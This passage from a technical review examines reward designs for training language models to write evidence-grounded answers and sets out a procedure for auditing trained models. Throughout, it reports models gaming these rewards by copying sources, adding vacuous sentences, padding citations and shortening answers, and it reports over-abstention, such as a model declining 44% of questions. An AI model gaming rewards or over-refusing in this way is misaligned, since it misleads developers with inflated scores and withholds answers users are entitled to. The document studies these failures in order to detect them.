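| Entailed | +1 | +1 |
| Neither | +1 | −1 |
| Contradicted | −1 | −1 |

Training makes a true step more likely even in a poor output, and a false step less likely even in a good one. The middle row matters for inference because a conclusion that the classifier can't confirm still gets a positive advantage in a good output, whereas a reward for support alone would give it no credit. But an invented claim that the evidence doesn't contradict also gets that positive advantage.

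Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy at picking the true answer from two candidates on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Training with the step scores also gave better results than rewarding correct answers alone.

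These results don't show how the method affects answers based on documents. The prompts contained only the question, so the model couldn't copy from the evidence used to judge it. If the evidence were in the prompt, a copied sentence would be entailed by it and would get a positive advantage whenever the output's advantage wasn't zero. The score also doesn't measure relevance, so the model could add true but pointless steps. Li and Ng found that traces were about as long as with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the model didn't do this on a large scale.

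### Rewarding the choice of evidence

Models have difficulty learning to combine several passages when they are rewarded only for correct answers. Suppose an answer depends on four passages and the model picks each with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. When it picks one of them, it also picks the other three only 0.8% of the time, so a good choice almost never leads to a reward. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) prove a general version of this in *LongRLVR* and add a direct reward for choosing the right evidence.

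Their model lists the numbers of the passages it needs before it answers, and a program compares the list with the correct one. Rewarding only recall, the share of needed passages on the list, would encourage the model to list everything. They therefore use an F-score that also takes account of precision but gives recall more weight:

F = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

If a question needs two of 32 passages, listing all 32 gives a recall of 1 but an F of only 0.25. Listing just one of the two gives 0.56. The full reward is

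reward = answer + 0.1 × F + 0.9 × answer × F

where "answer" is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with perfect evidence earns 2, a correct answer with none of the right evidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with perfect evidence earns 0.1. The small unconditional part gives the model something to learn from before it can answer, and the rest makes evidence valuable mainly as a way to a correct answer.

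After training on 46,000 generated questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 88.9 on Ruler's questions, compared with 73.2 when the reward counted only the answer. On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, the scores were 46.5 and 39.8. When Chen, Shieh and Bing rewarded only the evidence, a smaller model improved quickly at first and then got worse. With the full reward, removing the hardest questions from training cut the smaller model's gain on LongBench v2 from 5.6 points to 2.8. This fits the case for hard but sufficient evidence in the section on abstention rewards.

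This reward gives credit for a conclusion that the passages don't state if it matches the reference answer. It doesn't test whether the conclusion follows from the listed passages, so a model could list the right ones and then guess or answer from memory. It also ignores the answer's wording, so it doesn't discourage copying. Its strength is that it directly trains the first step of synthesis, finding everything that has to be combined.

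### Chains of citations for research agents

Research agents search the web over many steps and may have to identify several people or places before they can answer a question. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for each one it identifies.

Take an invented question: "In which city was the engineer born who designed the bridge that replaced the town's ferry in 1931?" A language model breaks it into three statements, which serve as a checklist, or rubric:

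1. The bridge replaced the ferry in 1931.
2. The engineer designed that bridge.
3. The engineer was born in the city.

A statement counts only if the final response names the bridge, engineer or city it refers to, the pages cited in the response support it, and other supported statements connect it to the answer. If the cited pages support statements 1 and 3 but not 2, no supported statement links the bridge to the engineer, so only statement 3 counts and the rubric score is one third.

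A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its rubric score compares with the best in the group. If another response completed the chain, the response with the missing link would earn 0.8 and the complete response would earn 1.

Of the designs discussed here, this one comes closest to rewarding a conclusion for the right reason. The agent must show the facts that together establish that the designer of the 1931 bridge was born in a certain city, but no single page has to state this. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, a 30-billion-parameter agent limited to 128,000 tokens scored 24.8% after training with this reward and 18.9% after training with a reward for the answer alone. It had scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, so rewarding only the answer made it slightly worse with this token limit. Zhang, Lv and colleagues attribute the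 difference to shortcuts, such as checking only some of the question's conditions.

An agent could satisfy the rubric by citing every page it opened, so only the first 20 links count. But the judge pools all the cited pages, so a citation doesn't have to appear next to the claim it supports. Copied sentences also earn full credit. The method also relies on generated questions that break neatly into linked steps and have one short answer, unlike many real research requests.

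### Rubrics for open-ended reports

Some tasks, such as writing a report on the causes of bridge corrosion, have no single correct answer. *RubricEM* (2026) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) train agents on such tasks with rubrics that a language model applies. *RubricEM* assigns credit separately to each stage of the work, so good planning can earn a reward even if the writing is poor. *DEEPRUBRIC* builds the question and the rubric from the same tree of evidence, which should prevent the rubric from requiring anything the evidence can't support.

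Whether a rubric rewards inference depends on its criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* turns each leaf of its tree into a separate criterion. A report could satisfy these criteria by listing the facts without drawing any conclusion, unless another criterion required one. For the footbridge, "states that fitting takes two weeks" rewards retrieval, while "estimates the reopening date and gives the assumption behind it" rewards the inference the user wanted.

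These rewards also depend on the judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) points out that researchers who previously trained models to cite sources assumed they needed a large or specialized judge, without comparing the alternatives. The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts loosely related citations will teach the agent to add more of them.

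### Testing for a conclusion directly

ASC can detect that a sentence is not copied, and rewards with reference answers can detect a correct conclusion, but none of these methods tests whether a sentence in a long answer combines evidence. A developer could try adapting ASC's vacuity test by running the checker on each authored sentence, first with all the passages and then with each source sentence alone. If the checker accepts the authored sentence only when given all the passages, that sentence probably draws on more than one part of the source, and the developer could give it extra credit.

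"The council ordered new hangers a week after it closed the bridge" would pass the test, because it needs one date from each passage. A plain paraphrase would usually fail and earn ordinary credit. The test would give wrong results for source sentences such as "They take ten weeks to make and two weeks to fit", whose meaning depends on the sentence before. The developer would first have to replace pronouns like "they" with the names of the things they refer to.

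A model could also game this test by joining two facts with "and". For example, "The council closed the bridge on 3 March and ordered new hangers on 10 March" needs both passages but contains no inference. The extra credit should therefore be small, and training should include questions whose known answers are not stated in the passages, so that joining facts is not enough to earn the full reward.

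## Auditing a trained model: a worked example

Whichever reward developers choose, they still have to find out whether training made the model more reliable or only taught it a shortcut, and a single score can't show which. For example, KnowRL's score on SimpleQA rose after training only because the score excludes questions the model declined. On the 500 questions that Amatya and colleagues used, the trained model declined 93%, up from 10%, and answered two correctly, down from nine.

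### The procedure

1. **Keep the untrained model as a control.** Give both models the same questions, passages, prompt and sampling settings.
2. **Set the limits before looking at the results.** The choice matters. Pham and colleagues had 60 results for rewards other than their own. A limit of one point on increases in copying, vacuous sentences and abstentions flagged 59 of them, and a limit of ten points flagged 29.
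3. **Record six numbers for each model.** These are the error rate of authored sentences, the number of supported authored sentences per answer, copy share, vacuous share, abstention rate and length. The error rate can fall because the model writes less, so it means little without the other five.
4. **Add questions that the passages don't answer,** to separate justified abstentions from excess ones.
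5. **Add questions whose answers the passages only imply,** to see whether the model still draws inferences.
6. **Score the answers with a checker and a judge that played no part in training.** The model may have learned to exploit the training checker's mistakes.
7. **Have people read a sample from both models,** without knowing which model wrote what.

### Building the two extra question sets

A developer can make unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) does this with changes such as removing a necessary fact from a passage or adding a figure that contradicts another. The changes vary in strength, and the mildest leave the question answerable. In the footbridge example, deleting the sentence about how long the hangers take to make and fit would make the question about the reopening date unanswerable, while changing "ten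 weeks" to "about ten weeks" would leave it answerable.

The mild versions identify models that abstain at any sign of a problem. On questions with a single passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of those it should have answered.

The answerable and unanswerable questions should also sound alike, or a model could tell them apart by their wording. Thakur and colleagues compared three question-writing models, picked the one whose two kinds of question were hardest to distinguish, and used it with the same steps to write both kinds. They also dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the wiki didn't cover the subject.

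*Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) provides QUIT, a ready-made set of 7,401 questions that can be used to test inferences. Its passages consist of hints that never name the answer. For example, when the question is which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles, the passage describes a player from Argentina who played for FC Barcelona and won the World Cup and several Ballon d'Or awards, and the answer is Lionel Messi. The researchers kept a question for testing only if none of six language models could answer it without a passage.

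QUIT suits models that may use background knowledge, because answering its questions requires knowing whose career fits the hints. A model trained to rely only on its passages could reasonably decline to answer. To audit such a model, a developer needs questions whose answers follow from the passages alone, like the one about the footbridge's reopening date. It helps to prepare two passages for each question, one that states the answer and one that only implies it. If training lowers accuracy only with the second kind of passage, the training has probably discouraged inference.

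### Three models and their verdicts

The results Pham and colleagues published for three trained models show how to reach a verdict. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the ordinary faithfulness reward, R, and Qwen3.5-9B on a reward that scored each sentence separately. All three runs used GRPO with a KL penalty.

The researchers record a shortcut if copy share, vacuous share or abstentions rise by more than three points, or if answers shrink below 85% of the length of the untrained model's answers. They apply this rule to each of their five question collections separately. The table applies it to the averages, which is simpler but less reliable.

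| Before → after training | Qwen3.5-4B, whole-answer reward | Llama-3.1-8B, whole-answer reward | Qwen3.5-9B, sentence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported authored sentences | 7.0% → 3.1% | 17.9% → 12.5% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
| Supported authored sentences per answer | 2.16 → 1.59 | 1.06 → 1.10 | 2.17 → 2.16 |
| Copy share | 29.8% → 22.7% | 38.0% → 41.3% | 28.1% → 30.9% |
| Vacuous share | 26.3% → 53.8% | 24.2% → 25.5% | 27.9% → 25.7% |
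| Abstentions | 5.3% → 43.9% | 4.7% → 4.0% | 4.9% → 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 104 → 59 | 50 → 49 | 97 → 92 |
| Limits exceeded | Vacuity, abstention, length | Copying | Abstention |

Qwen3.5-4B's error rate improved the most, but the model exceeded three of the four limits on all five collections. On ASQA, the share of expected answers it found fell from 46% to 36%.

The first two rows of the table make this model look better than it is, because abstentions seem to count as authored sentences. On ELI5, another model in the study declined 95% of the questions and still averaged 1.1 supported authored sentences per answer. Abstentions can therefore lower the error rate and keep the sentence count up. Without vacuous sentences, which probably include many of the abstentions, Qwen3.5-4B went from roughly 1.6 supported authored sentences per answer to 0.8.

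Many of its abstentions were probably justified, though. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, found that the passages didn't contain the answer to 77% of this model's ELI5 test questions and 71% of its ExpertQA ones. The trained model declined 76% of the ELI5 questions and 71% of the ExpertQA ones. It might have declined the wrong ones, but across all four models trained with this reward, 79% of abstentions were on questions that the passages didn't answer. If Qwen3.5-4B was typical of the four, it rightly declined about 35% of all questions, up from under 5%, and wrongly declined about 9%, up from under 1%.

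So Qwen3.5-4B's training fails as an attempt to make the model write more reliably. The model became much more cautious, which some developers may want, but its lower error rate doesn't show that its sentences got better. To test that, a developer would have to compare error rates only on questions the model tried to answer both before and after training.

Llama-3.1-8B is a closer case. Its copy share rose by 3.3 points, just over the limit, and it would have passed with a limit of four points. Differences this small may not mean much, since the untrained model's vacuous share on ASQA differed by up to 2.7 points between two separate passes of generating answers. The error rate fell by 30%, and the model wrote as many supported sentences of its own as before. Its answers were about as long, and it abstained no more often. This looks like a real improvement with a modest increase in copying,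 which would be acceptable in a product whose users don't mind quotation.

Qwen3.5-9B exceeded only the limit on abstention, and most of the extra abstentions were probably correct. Across the four models trained with the sentence reward, 94% of abstentions were on questions that the passages didn't answer, compared with 85% before training. A developer could reasonably overrule the limit and accept this model based on the averages, but the results for the separate collections make that harder to justify.

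### What the averages hide

Qwen3.5-9B's copy share rose by 2.8 points on average, which is within the limit, but it rose by 3.4 to 3.9 points on ASQA, RAGTruth and ClapNQ and by only one or two points on ELI5 and ExpertQA. Abstentions rose from 4% to 28% on ELI5 and from 7% to 19% on ExpertQA, and hardly rose on the other three collections. The model therefore exceeded the copying limit on the three collections where the passages usually contained the answer, and the abstention limit on the two where they usually didn't. Overall, the model's own sentences probably became slightly more reliable, but it also copied slightly more.

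The separate results for Llama-3.1-8B are more encouraging on some datasets. The model stayed within every limit on ClapNQ and ExpertQA, but copying rose by 4.7 points on ASQA and 6.0 on ELI5, and the vacuous share rose by 5.2 points on RAGTruth. Its error rate on ClapNQ fell from 14.0% to 5.6%, so at least some of its improvement didn't depend on a shortcut. A developer whose users ask questions like ClapNQ's, which a single passage usually answers, could accept this model with few reservations.

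The same reward also led to different shortcuts in different model families, so an audit of one model doesn't show what the reward will do to another. Before training, all four models abstained on 4% to 5% of questions. With the whole-answer reward, that rose to 23% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44% for Qwen3.5-4B. Neither Llama model abstained far more often, but both copied more, by 3.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. The similar starting abstention rates don't explain this difference, but the Llama models already copied more before training, which may have made copying easier to reinforce. With one training run per model, chance could also have played a part.

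These verdicts don't cover inference, because the study had no questions to test it. Any of the three models might have become less willing to work out a reopening date without changing any of the six numbers.

### How far to trust the measurements

Copy share and length come from counting words, and a fixed rule identifies abstentions, so these numbers don't depend on a language model's judgment. The error rate does, and Amatya and colleagues show how much such judgments can vary.

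Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand to test the claim checker VeriScore. Among the claims on which they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. An error rate based on its rejections would therefore count many sound claims as errors.

Missed errors matter more when a model makes few mistakes. Gemma accepted about 95% of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences. If its verdicts were only as reliable as VeriScore's, nearly half of the real errors would be among the sentences it accepted, so people need to read accepted sentences as well as rejected ones. Qwen3.5-9B's improvement from 4.7% to 3.1% is also too small to confirm with a short reading session. People would need to read about 2,400 sentences from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For Llama-3.1-8B's larger fall, about 700 would be enough.

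Changing the evidence had an even larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and two methods moved from just below the untrained model to above it. This doesn't undermine the three verdicts, because each trained model and its control read the same passages, but it would undermine an audit if the developer updated the document collection after testing the control. The verdicts may also not hold with a different search system, especially for abstention, which depends on how often the passages contain the answer.

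The choice of judge also matters. Regrading TruthfulQA answers with a different language model changed up to a third of the labels and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. That five-point difference is about as large as Llama-3.1-8B's whole improvement, so a developer should score the control and the trained model with the same judge. Large effects were more robust. Two methods that lost 18 and 25 points of accuracy under the first judge still did much worse than the untrained model under the second.

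A second opinion is therefore most useful for small improvements. Pham and colleagues used two other checkers, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 and AlignScore:

- Both accepted more of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences after training on all five collections, which strengthens the case for a real improvement.
- For Qwen3.5-9B, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 found an improvement on all five. AlignScore's only published result for this run, on ExpertQA, rose by just 0.3 points.
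- For Qwen3.5-4B, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 accepted slightly fewer sentences than before on RAGTruth and ClapNQ, although Gemma had found fewer errors there.

MiniCheck-Flan-T5 is a relative of the checker used for the reward, so its agreement is weaker evidence than AlignScore's.

### Correcting the judge's score

A sample of human labels can also correct the judge's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing. Let q₁ be the share of supported sentences that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Then

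true supported share = (accepted share + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

On RAGTruth's human labels, q₀ and q₁ averaged 0.81 for Gemma. Suppose q₁ is 0.92 and q₀ is 0.70, which gives that average. With these values, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate falls from 15.9% to 7.2%, a larger improvement than in the raw scores.

This assumes the judge is equally good at catching both versions' errors, which may not be true. Training removes the errors a checker notices, so the remaining ones may be harder for any judge to spot. If Gemma caught only half of the trained model's errors, the error rate after training would be 10.6%. The improvement would disappear if Gemma caught only about 36% of them. That would be a large drop from 70%, so the conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B is fairly safe under these assumptions. The same values of q₀ and q₁ would give the untrained Qwen3.5-9B a supported share of 105%, which is impossible,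 so the judge's accuracy must differ between models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Gemma-4-31B, the judge in Pham and colleagues' study, scored it 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 21.8 points, because the judge was much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Judging whether a passage supports a sentence is a different task, but the judge's accuracy varied there too. People agreed with its judgments on 85.5% of sentences from the untrained models and 90.8% of those from models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit.

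Fiedler therefore advises labelling a sample from each model and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels gave a margin of error of five points either way. That many labels can reveal a badly biased judge, but a developer would need far more to confirm an improvement as small as Qwen3.5-9B's.
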